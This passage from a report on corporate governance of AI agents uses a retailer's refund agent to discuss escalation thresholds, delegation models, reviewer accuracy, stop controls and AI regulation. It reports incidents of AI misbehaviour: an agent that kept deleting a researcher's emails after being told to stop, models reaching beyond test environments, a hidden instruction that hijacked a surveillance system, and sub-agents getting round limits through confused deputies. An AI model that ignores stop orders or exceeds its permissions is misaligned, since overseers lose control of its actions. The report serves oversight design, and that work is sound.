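Engineers can enforce the second and third triggers without relying on the agent's judgment, by listing the irreversible actions and capping the payment. The first trigger is less reliable if the probability comes from the agent. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models cases from records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or pass the case on when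 its prediction had a 53% chance of being right. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, that point was 91%. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

Newer models may be better at assessing their own reliability, but models within one family differ enough that a retailer can't assume its escalation rate will stay the same when it changes models. It should estimate error rates from refunds that people have checked and, before deploying a new version, measure how often the agent escalates with it.

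A written rule also has to tell people what to do with the cases they receive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has each referral name the person who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, the recommended action, why the software cannot decide, what has paused, and what will restart it. The retailer's rule might read:

"The agent may not pay a refund above $200 until a refund supervisor approves it. The agent sends the supervisor the complaint, the order record, the amount it recommends and the reason for the referral. The supervisor may approve, reduce or refuse the refund. Only this payment waits. If nobody decides within four hours, the case goes to the head of customer service, and the agent still may not pay. We expect 200 cases a day."

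The instruction for unanswered cases determines who is affected by a staff shortage. If the agent could pay after four hours without an answer, a long queue would let refunds bypass the limit. Under this rule, customers wait instead, which may be the wrong choice for someone owed a large sum. The rule includes the expected number of cases because, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a percentage alone does not define a policy. Reviewing 2% of refunds means making 200 decisions a day, and someone has to schedule the people to make them. The same source advises organisations to make sure the named owner can stop, revise or narrow an action before making that person accountable for it.

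### Choosing indicators

A single score is a poor basis for deciding whether an agent may keep its autonomy. Lonkar proves that, for any weighted average of several qualities, one system can score higher than another overall while being worse on the quality that matters most. For example, an agent could raise its score with faster and more courteous replies while sending more refunds to the wrong account. Lonkar proposes setting a separate maximum for each critical kind of error and comparing overall scores only among systems that stay within these limits.

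Useful indicators for the retailer include mistaken refunds found each week, the share of planted errors caught, the age of the oldest case in the queue, and the money paid out each hour. The retailer should also count deserved refunds that the agent refused, since these don't show up in the $1 million budget.

Other indicators show whether the controls are working. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest, as an illustrative target, that at least 98% of an agent's actions should pass through a point where software can block them. At 10,000 refunds a day, that would allow 200 to escape the check, and those could be the 200 largest. Their table also sends any bypass to the council, which makes it safer than the target alone. They add that the council should worry if the system no longer refuses any excessive requests, since this may mean that the check isn't running.

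### Revising limits as evidence arrives

Every number in the refund calculation can change. The model may improve, fraudsters may learn what it accepts, and reviewers may leave. Xavier proposes a fixed review every three or six months that covers incidents, near misses, model updates and changes in autonomy, along with "if-then" triggers that tighten controls or suspend a use without waiting for the next review.

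Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, goes further and adjusts delegation continuously. The method is Bayesian: it assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and updates them as evidence arrives. In Dixon's application to investment, an AI system recommends one decision and an established process recommends another. The policy blends them:

final decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

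α sets how closely the organisation follows the AI system, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). To choose α, the policy weighs the expected return against penalties for financial risk, for relying on the AI system when the evidence is uncertain, for departing from the established process, and for the cost of intervening. It also accounts for how today's choice affects later ones.

The penalty for uncertain evidence depends on a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

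Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H is high when several states of the market seem about equally likely. D measures how far the probabilities have shifted since the last decision, and C is the probability-weighted average loss across the possible states. The policy multiplies Belief-at-Risk by α and by a penalty weight, λ. The penalty for uncertainty is therefore zero when the AI system has no influence, and it increases as the system's influence grows.

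The board's risk appetite sets the size of the penalties. A more cautious board would want a higher λ, which reduces delegation on the same evidence. Whether λ is high or low, delegation decreases when the evidence becomes uncertain and increases when it improves.

Dixon first tested the policy on simulated markets. In 500 simulations with an AI system that became unreliable, the portfolio's worst fall averaged about 35% when the investor followed the system without restraint and 12.5% under the policy. When the AI system was excellent, the policy reduced the portfolio's annual growth from 8.9% to 6.1%.

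Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules, such as a fixed share of delegation or a confidence threshold, in four conditions with 100 simulations each. The policy scored highest in three. In the fourth, where the AI system was persistently poor, a rule that reduced the system's influence in favour of the established process did slightly better. These results overstate the policy's advantage, because the score penalises much the same things that the policy was designed to avoid. The policy only tied with the confidence threshold when they were ranked by investment return relative to risk.

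The second set of tests replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, some of which Dixon deliberately degraded. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 cut the AI system's average influence from 0.75 to 0.54. Replacing degraded evidence with the original raised average influence from 0.26 to 0.76, while changing only the AI system's reported confidence made no difference. These results show that the controls respond in the intended direction, but not that a company would make better decisions with them. Caution again had a drawback, since the policy did much worse than the unrestrained AI system when the system's outputs were reliable, although it did better when they were unreliable. Dixon leaves tests on live systems to future work.

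A retailer could let its review threshold move with the error rate, though it can't usefully blend two opinions on whether a customer deserves a refund. If checks suggested that the error rate on large refunds had risen from 2% to 4%, the amount at which a review pays for itself would fall from $187.50 to $93.75. Directors would struggle to choose between λ values of 1.5 and 2.5 unless the officer worked out the expected losses, delays and review costs for each.

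Limits could tighten automatically, because tightening them by mistake would mainly cause extra reviews and delay. Loosening them should need the council's approval, because a month with few reported mistakes may mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped noticing its mistakes.

### May an AI system set the thresholds itself?

An AI system could recalculate every threshold each night, which few officers would have time to do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to American administrative law for guidance on this kind of delegation. That law governs agencies that know more about their subjects than Congress, which created them, but may not share its aims. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The agency must then give its real reasons and consider all the evidence in the record, so that judges can check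 its procedure even when they can't judge the technical answer.

Caputo applies this to the thresholds at which AI developers run full risk evaluations. An AI system might research and propose a threshold if it had a clear principle and followed a set process, while an accountable human might still accept or reject the result. Caputo also suggests that humans, or AI systems under close human instruction, may need to set some critical thresholds because lives depend on them. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and the analogy has limits. A court can overturn an agency's decision partly because the agency must explain itself truthfully, but Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it actually follows.

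For refunds, that problem is manageable because people can check the calculation without trusting the explanation. The retailer could ask an AI system to propose the threshold that minimises the cost of errors and reviews while keeping expected losses below $1 million. The system would have to list the error rates, catch rates and costs it used, and the officer could recompute the threshold in a spreadsheet.

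Getting reliable inputs is the more serious difficulty. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to compare the expected costs of acting and escalating. It chose correctly in almost every case when they gave it an accuracy figure for its prediction. When they removed that figure, the model made up its own, and its success rate fell to about 84%. So an AI system may calculate thresholds well when people supply measured error rates, but less well when it has to estimate its own reliability.

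The retailer should therefore keep the refund agent from proposing its own limits, and take the error rates from cases people have checked. A separate system could propose raising the threshold from $200 to $250 and state the expected effect on losses and workload. Someone with the authority to refuse would then decide. The board would still set the $1 million budget, since an AI system allowed to change it could make any threshold look acceptable.

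## What do operational teams control, and when can they stop a system?

The council that approves the retailer's limits might meet once a month. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute takes about 864,000 between meetings, so the council will never see most of them. The limits determine some of those actions in advance. The rest depend on how the operational team has configured the agent, including which records it can open, which actions it can take without asking, and what it does when an instruction is unclear.

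Many agents run for much shorter stretches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Frequent checks leave more decisions to people, but those people also belong to the operational team, so the council is no more involved in the decisions.

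### Who controls what

The operational team has four main roles, though one person may hold several of them.

| Role | At the retailer | Controls | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Head of customer service | The agent's job and instructions | The whole service, by withdrawing the agent |
| Engineer | IT staff | The agent's version, permissions, credentials and logs | The agent, by cutting off its access |
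| Human reviewer | Refund supervisor | Decisions on the cases the agent refers | A single payment, and the agent if the company allows it |
| User | Customer or clerk | The request and the information in it | Their own request |

Permissions define what the agent may do, and credentials are the passwords or digital keys that let it into other systems. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent have its own identity, tied to a named owner, and that it never use a shared account or its owner's login. If the refund agent shared an account with the warehouse software, payment records would not show which one had paid a customer. An engineer who closed the account to stop the refunds would also stop the deliveries.

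The engineer also decides what the logs record, which determines what anyone can find out later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited the agents' actions. A developer who works alone with an agent fills all four roles, so other people might not notice that the logs are missing.

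### How settings change the limits

According to *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), the controls on coding agents include approval prompts, permission modes, lists of allowed and forbidden actions, and options that suppress the prompts. Users can often loosen these controls. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports that by June 2026 about half of the agent's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

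How much autonomy an agent gets may depend more on the person using it than on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Neither explained the remaining variation, roughly 70%, which may partly reflect how individual developers treat particular tasks. A council that wants closer supervision of security work than of testing therefore can't assume that developers will make the same distinction.

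An organisation can use central settings to return some of that discretion to the oversight function. In Claude Code, for example, administrators can set everyone's default permission mode or disable the mode in which an automated check replaces most approval prompts.

### Agents that create other agents

An agent may divide its work by creating other agents, called sub-agents. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each sub-agent only the permissions its task requires, and never more than the agent that created it has. Suppose the refund agent can read orders and pay up to $200, and it creates a sub-agent to examine photographs of damaged goods. The sub-agent needs permission to view the photographs, but not to make payments.

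The rule that no sub-agent may have a higher limit than its parent does not by itself cap their total spending. If the refund agent created ten sub-agents with a $200 limit each, all ten would comply, but together they could pay $2,000 on one complaint. Their payments therefore have to come out of a shared budget. Reid and colleagues also suggest capping the number of sub-agents and the computing resources they use.

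A sub-agent can also get around its limits by asking an agent with more authority to act for it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The photograph checker might tell the refund agent to pay $150, and the refund agent might treat the message as a legitimate order, because developers generally don't train language models to question the authority behind a prompt. The remedy is to check authority before each sensitive action as well as at the start of a task, which also lets an engineer withdraw a permission during the task.

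Stopping a parent agent may not stop its sub-agents. Reid and colleagues therefore want a shutdown signal to pass down to every sub-agent, and each sub-agent to have a time limit in case the signal fails.

### How much authority do organisations give AI?

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering, conducted in March and April 2026. Six worked in safety-critical or regulated industries such as defence and banking, three in the public sector, eight in business software and related services, and one in aviation planning.

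The safety-critical and regulated organisations deliberately kept AI's authority narrow. Several safety-critical ones let AI complete code only within components that people had defined. An architect of driver-assistance systems said the industry did not yet have methods to show that an AI system could meet their target of one failure per 100 million hours. The business software companies gave AI wide authority in software development but generally little in their finished products. A mistake in a live product reaches customers, while one made during development may only waste a reviewer's time.

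One public-sector organisation was an exception. About 94% of its development staff used AI tools every day, and agents helped write requirements, code and tests, although managers were still drafting the policies. Its main safeguard was that the model never received citizens' raw personal data. Restricting a system's access to data may therefore allow an organisation to use it for more tasks.

Bosch and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that AI becomes dangerous when its authority outgrows the organisation's testing, containment and supervision, and that stricter controls than that authority requires cause unnecessary friction. A bank in their study accepted some of that friction by requiring human involvement in every AI system. Their sample shows a range of practices but not how common each one is, and senior staff may not know which settings individual users have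 loosened.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad. A better test is to plant bad requests and measure how many the users reject.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

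Anthropic published these results in support of its decision to replace most approval prompts with the automated check. The testers also had less reason to be careful in a test environment than engineers protecting their own systems. These low stakes don't easily explain the decline during long sessions, because the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning.

Errors are also hard to catch when nothing looks wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers who each worked on six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they are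 is a poor way to find weak reviews.

A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty. The programmers' success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but the improvement still gives the retailer a reason to tell supervisors how many planted errors they missed. Skilled Python programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

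Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than others for six of seven types of action. These are self-reports, so they don't show how many harmful actions got through. Using interviews and a survey, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Agent Do It?* that scrutiny also depends on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn against software that treats repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

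Rules written in advance help only if they decide whether an action is allowed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond its task. People who judged every action blocked about 60% of these. People who first wrote standing rules blocked about 40%, although Yan did not assign all of them at random. The rule writers chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. An oversight function that sends every difficult case to a person may likewise be postponing a decision it should make itself.

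### Approving, watching and correcting

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning work with them, watching them run and reviewing the results, as well as by approving single actions.

Experienced users seem to move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted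 agents only 3.5% to 5.2% of the time, but once the agent had finished, they asked for corrections after about 46% of prompts.

Correcting an agent afterwards works for code that nobody has released, but not for a refund that has already reached a customer's bank. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run, because checking outputs does not reliably catch errors. Reviewing plans may be more useful for the retailer. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but they show that people do challenge plans. A supervisor could approve the agent's approach to a new kind of complaint before the agent handles a thousand of them.

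None of these experiments tested staff who review refunds, and refund supervisors may do better than developers who want to finish a task. But the retailer can't assume that its supervisors will catch 80% of mistaken large refunds, as its loss calculation does. If they caught only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, losses would reach about $1.19 million a year, above the board's $1 million budget, even if they reviewed every large refund.

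### Stop authority

Stop authority is the right to halt a system without first getting permission. In car factories that follow Toyota's system, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord or presses a button to call a team leader. If the two of them cannot fix it before the car reaches a set point, the line stops. In US offshore oil and gas work, anyone on site may stop a task that creates an imminent danger, and a designated person decides when it may resume.

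People can still be reluctant to use this right because others see the delay but not the accident it may have prevented. Workers are likely to hesitate if the danger is uncertain, the schedule is tight or their manager disliked the last false alarm. They are more likely to act if stops are routine and short and help comes quickly.

Operational teams first need a reliable way to stop an AI agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. The model processes an instruction as more text, so the stop control has to work outside the model, for example by cancelling the agent's credentials. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause an agent, remove its access, reverse actions that are not yet final, and return the work to people. The retailer's supervisors should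 be able to block the agent's payments without calling an engineer.

The system also needs a safe state to stop in. A consultant told Bosch and colleagues about a $5 million underwater vehicle that went off course during a controlled test, after engineers had extended its autonomy without repeating earlier tests. A kill switch halted it. A defence surveillance organisation had more trouble stopping an AI system after a tester's hidden instruction made it talk about puppies instead of ships. The only remedy was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned. Staff will be slower to use a switch that destroys months of work, so engineers should save earlier versions they can restore.

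For the refund agent, a safe stop would mean completing or cancelling each payment in progress, starting no new ones and passing the queue to clerks. The clerks need to remember how to handle refunds, which is one reason to reserve some decisions for people, as Reid and colleagues advise.

Finally, the person who stops the agent needs protection from blame. Suppose refunds double on a Saturday, to $34,500 an hour. The automatic halt triggers at $40,000, so a supervisor has to decide whether to stop the agent. If the extra refunds are mistakes, they cost $17,250 an hour. If they come from a product recall, halting for an hour delays about 833 refunds, which costs perhaps $2 each, or about $1,670 in total. Halting would cost less on average even if four in five alarms were false.

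But a supervisor who followed that policy would be wrong four times out of five, and might stop using the switch after the second complaint from a manager. The retailer should judge each halt by what the supervisor knew at the time, and promise not to punish supervisors for halts made in good faith. Someone other than the head of customer service, whose targets depend on the agent, should review the halts.

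## What do laws and voluntary commitments require of each layer?

The retailer chose its refund council, its $200 threshold and its rules for stopping the agent largely for its own reasons. Consumer and data protection laws limit what the agent may do to customers, but few rules specify how a retailer must divide the work of supervising it. Governments and regulators have gone further with developers of frontier models, organisations that use AI for decisions such as hiring, and financial firms.

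| Rules | Whom they cover | Do they bind? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on human oversight | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Yes | Apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, if they sign | No, but it offers a way to meet duties that do | In use since 2025 |
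| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six American companies | No | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million a year | Yes | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Published in January 2026 |
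| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Financial institutions | No, but the central bank considers them in its supervision | Apply in stages from October 2027 |
| Britain's Senior Managers regime | Senior staff of financial firms | Yes | In force since 2016, with reforms proposed |
| US model-risk guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | Revised in April 2026, with generative and agentic AI left out |

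### How much force do the voluntary commitments have?

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from what such models can do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 code of practice, describes one way to comply. A company that doesn't sign it must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed only this chapter.

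The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the duty would cover 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years.

No such law backs the White House Accord, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord calls for four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026)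 explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Accord mentions possible future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

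California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, but the law leaves the design of that governance to the company. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

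If a signatory of the Accord wrote into its California framework that a board committee would review every external audit, skipping a review could break state law. A $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, though a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might harm it more. Congress has tried to override state AI laws, but Duball reports that state legislatures continue to pass them.

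### What must the board do?

The EU code requires signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation" and separates four: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It assigns oversight to the "management body in its supervisory function" or another suitable independent body. The wording is awkward because company law differs between countries. In Germany a separate supervisory board oversees the executives, while in Britain executives and outside directors usually sit on one board.

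A signatory is presumed to meet the requirement if it gives oversight to a specific board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or to an independent council. Smaller signatories may give it to one director. A signatory can choose another structure, but it then has to show that its responsibilities are clear.

The committee oversees the company's "processes and measures", so it could fulfil its role by checking that staff follow the company's safety framework, without ever voting on a model's release. The code also requires something close to a risk appetite, but does not assign it to the board. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must justify why the risk is acceptable and add a safety margin, since tests may understate a model's abilities.

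For the framework that contains these criteria, the European Commission's text requires only the approvals that the company's own procedures call for. A safety team could therefore write the criteria and the chief executive could sign them before the board sees them. A board that wants to set the company's risk appetite has to reserve that decision for itself.

The code is firmer about resources, requiring management bodies to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because thorough tests of a large model use the same chips that researchers need to train the next one. Without access to those chips, even a well-staffed safety team could only read other people's test results, not check them.

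The Accord is more specific about what information directors should receive. Under the Accord, the board committee should receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. The committee would then not have to rely solely on an executive who wanted to release a model quickly. The companies have since set a soft deadline of January 31, 2027, by which each will "aim to hold" a committee meeting to review compliance, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

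SB 53 gives directors another source of information about risks. Large developers must let staff who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously within the company, and must share these reports and the responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director or officer it accuses of wrongdoing. With quarterly sharing, an urgent warning could take three months to reach the board, so a company would be wise to send the most serious reports immediately.

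### Who owns the risk, and who challenges the owner?

Under the EU code, executives who run the business activities that create systemic risk, such as the heads of research and product, also own that risk and manage the response to serious incidents. They assign narrower responsibilities to operational managers, such as the manager of one research area or product.

There are two reasons to make the people with the most to gain from a release responsible for the risk. The head of research decides which abilities to train into a model and when to stop, and nobody else can reduce the risk as easily. Also, if a separate safety department owned the risk, researchers could treat safety as that department's problem.

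To balance this, the code assigns support and monitoring, including risk assessments, to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. Under the European Commission's text, this person may not also run research, product development or any other main part of the business that could create such risk. A chief executive would be a poor fit, since research and product both report to them. For smaller companies, the code requires only that some executive do the job, and does not explicitly bar that person from also doing research or product work.

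Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model could help a beginner attack a city's water supply. The head of product, who owns the risk, proposes a filter that blocks such requests and wants to release the model on Monday. The chief risk officer's staff get past the filter in an afternoon. The code allows the company to proceed only if the company has determined that the risk is acceptable, but it does not specify who decides this, so the chief risk officer may have a veto in one company and only a right to object in another.

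The developer must report on the model to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. The office would learn that an executive had overruled the risk staff only if the company described the disagreement in the report.

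Staff need to be willing to raise such disagreements. The code commits signatories to a healthy risk culture and gives examples. In its examples, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Staff also use internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports. This is a better sign than a low number of complaints, which could mean that nothing is wrong or that everyone is afraid to complain.

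The list also includes not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risk that they reasonably believe to be true. The drafting experts thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers had gaps and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for anonymous reports.

The Accord assigns ownership less precisely. Companies should have controls covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links that last point to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached beyond their test environments. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems the team finds. As Mascellino describes it, the Accord requires the external auditor and the board committee to be independent, but not the internal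 team. A company could apparently place that team under the head of product, which the EU code would not allow for a chief risk officer.

### Auditors and the Three Lines Model

The remaining responsibility in the EU code is assurance, which means giving the board or another independent body good reason to be confident that the company's risk management is adequate. The code suggests assigning this to a chief audit executive or head of internal audit, with support from an internal audit function and from outsiders "as appropriate". Every signatory must also assess its framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and record any failures to follow the framework.

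These four responsibilities closely resemble the Three Lines Model. The Accord's four layers overlap with it less neatly.

| Job | Three Lines Model | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage the risk | First line | Ownership, by executives in research or product and their managers | Controls during training and deployment |
| Support and challenge the owners | Second line | Support and monitoring, by an executive outside research and product | Internal team that checks the controls |
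| Test the arrangement from inside | Third line, internal audit | Assurance, by internal audit or an equivalent | No separate layer |
| Test it from outside | Not one of the lines | External assurance where appropriate | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Supervise for the whole organisation | Governing body, which has no number | Oversight, by a board committee or independent council | Independent board committee |

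The Accord's internal team seems to combine the second and third lines. It checks controls as a second-line function would, but the Accord's reporting arrangements also refer to internal auditors, who could not belong to any other layer. Combining the roles requires fewer staff, but if the team helps engineers design a monitoring system and later audits it, it will be judging its own advice.

The Accord partly makes up for this by requiring an external auditor, whereas under the EU code the need for one depends on the circumstances. The code generally expects outside evaluators to test models, and a company that uses none must justify its decision to the AI Office. But testing a model differs from auditing the company. An evaluator might find that a model can write dangerous software, while an auditor would check whether staff had run the required tests and what happened to the results.

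The Accord's first deadlines also mean that auditors may start work before there is a standard to audit against. According to Stan, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, along with the planned board meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the board committees may have plans but few results to review when they first meet.

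### What must operational teams do?

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to the people who build and use high-risk systems. Such systems include AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. But if the retailer had shops in France and bought an agent to rank job applicants there, the retailer would be the deployer of a high-risk system and the seller would be its provider.

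Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing the ranking agent must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its rankings, and disregard or reverse them. They must also be able to halt the agent in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight must be stronger where the risk or the system's autonomy is greater. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

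Under Article 26, the retailer, as deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions, choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It would also have to monitor the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. If the retailer had reason to think the agent posed a risk to applicants' health, safety or rights, it would have to suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities.

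A recruiter who sees that the agent ranks older applicants lower, but needs a director's consent to ignore the ranking, does not have the authority that Article 26 requires. For high-risk systems, the Act therefore governs how much authority the person overseeing the agent must have, which the retailer could decide for itself for refunds.

Neither article sets a minimum number of errors that overseers must catch. A deployer could appoint trained people, give them a working stop button and still miss most of the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, had the power to refuse dangerous commands but rarely used it. The Act also contains little about directors. Providers need an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff, but the company decides which matters reach the board.

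These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. A 2026 amendment moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A retailer that buys a ranking agent now can still ask the vendor for the features that Article 14 describes, which will cost less than replacing the agent later.

Developers' operational teams also have to report incidents quickly. Signatories of the EU code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure that involves their model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement. SB 53 allows fifteen days for critical safety incidents, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

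Companies must escalate incidents internally fast enough to meet these deadlines. If an engineer discovers on Friday evening that a model helped to shut down a power station, and the incident team doesn't read the engineer's message until Monday morning, the two-day limit may already have passed. A cautious company would count the two days from when the engineer noticed.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI gives organisations that only deploy agents the most direct advice on dividing the work. It suggests that leaders set the goals and permitted uses of agents, product teams design and monitor them, security staff set and test protections, and users follow the company's rules. A retailer could divide the work this way without hiring anyone. The framework also recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and regular checks that approvers are still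 paying attention.

### Named people in finance

When a committee is responsible for a risk, its individual members may not feel responsible for it. Britain's Senior Managers regime addresses this by assigning duties to named people. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual executives to account for their banks' failures. It began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

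A regulator generally has to approve people before they take up senior roles, and a written statement sets out which parts of the business each person is responsible for. Banks also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, which makes gaps easier to see. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

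Regulators have already applied the regime to a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The bank paid £48.65 million in fines. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier properly. A bank that buys an AI agent depends on a supplier in much the same way.

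Suppose a British bank uses an agent to decide whether to reimburse victims of fraud. Its chief operations officer might be responsible for the technology, the head of retail banking for how the bank treats customers when it uses the agent, and the chief risk officer for the framework of controls. The regulators have not created a separate senior role for AI, and doing so could lead the other three to assume that the agent was someone else's responsibility. It is unclear how much testing counts as reasonable when an agent makes thousands of decisions a day. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers.

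In July 2025, the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer roles. They did not propose dropping the duty to take reasonable steps.

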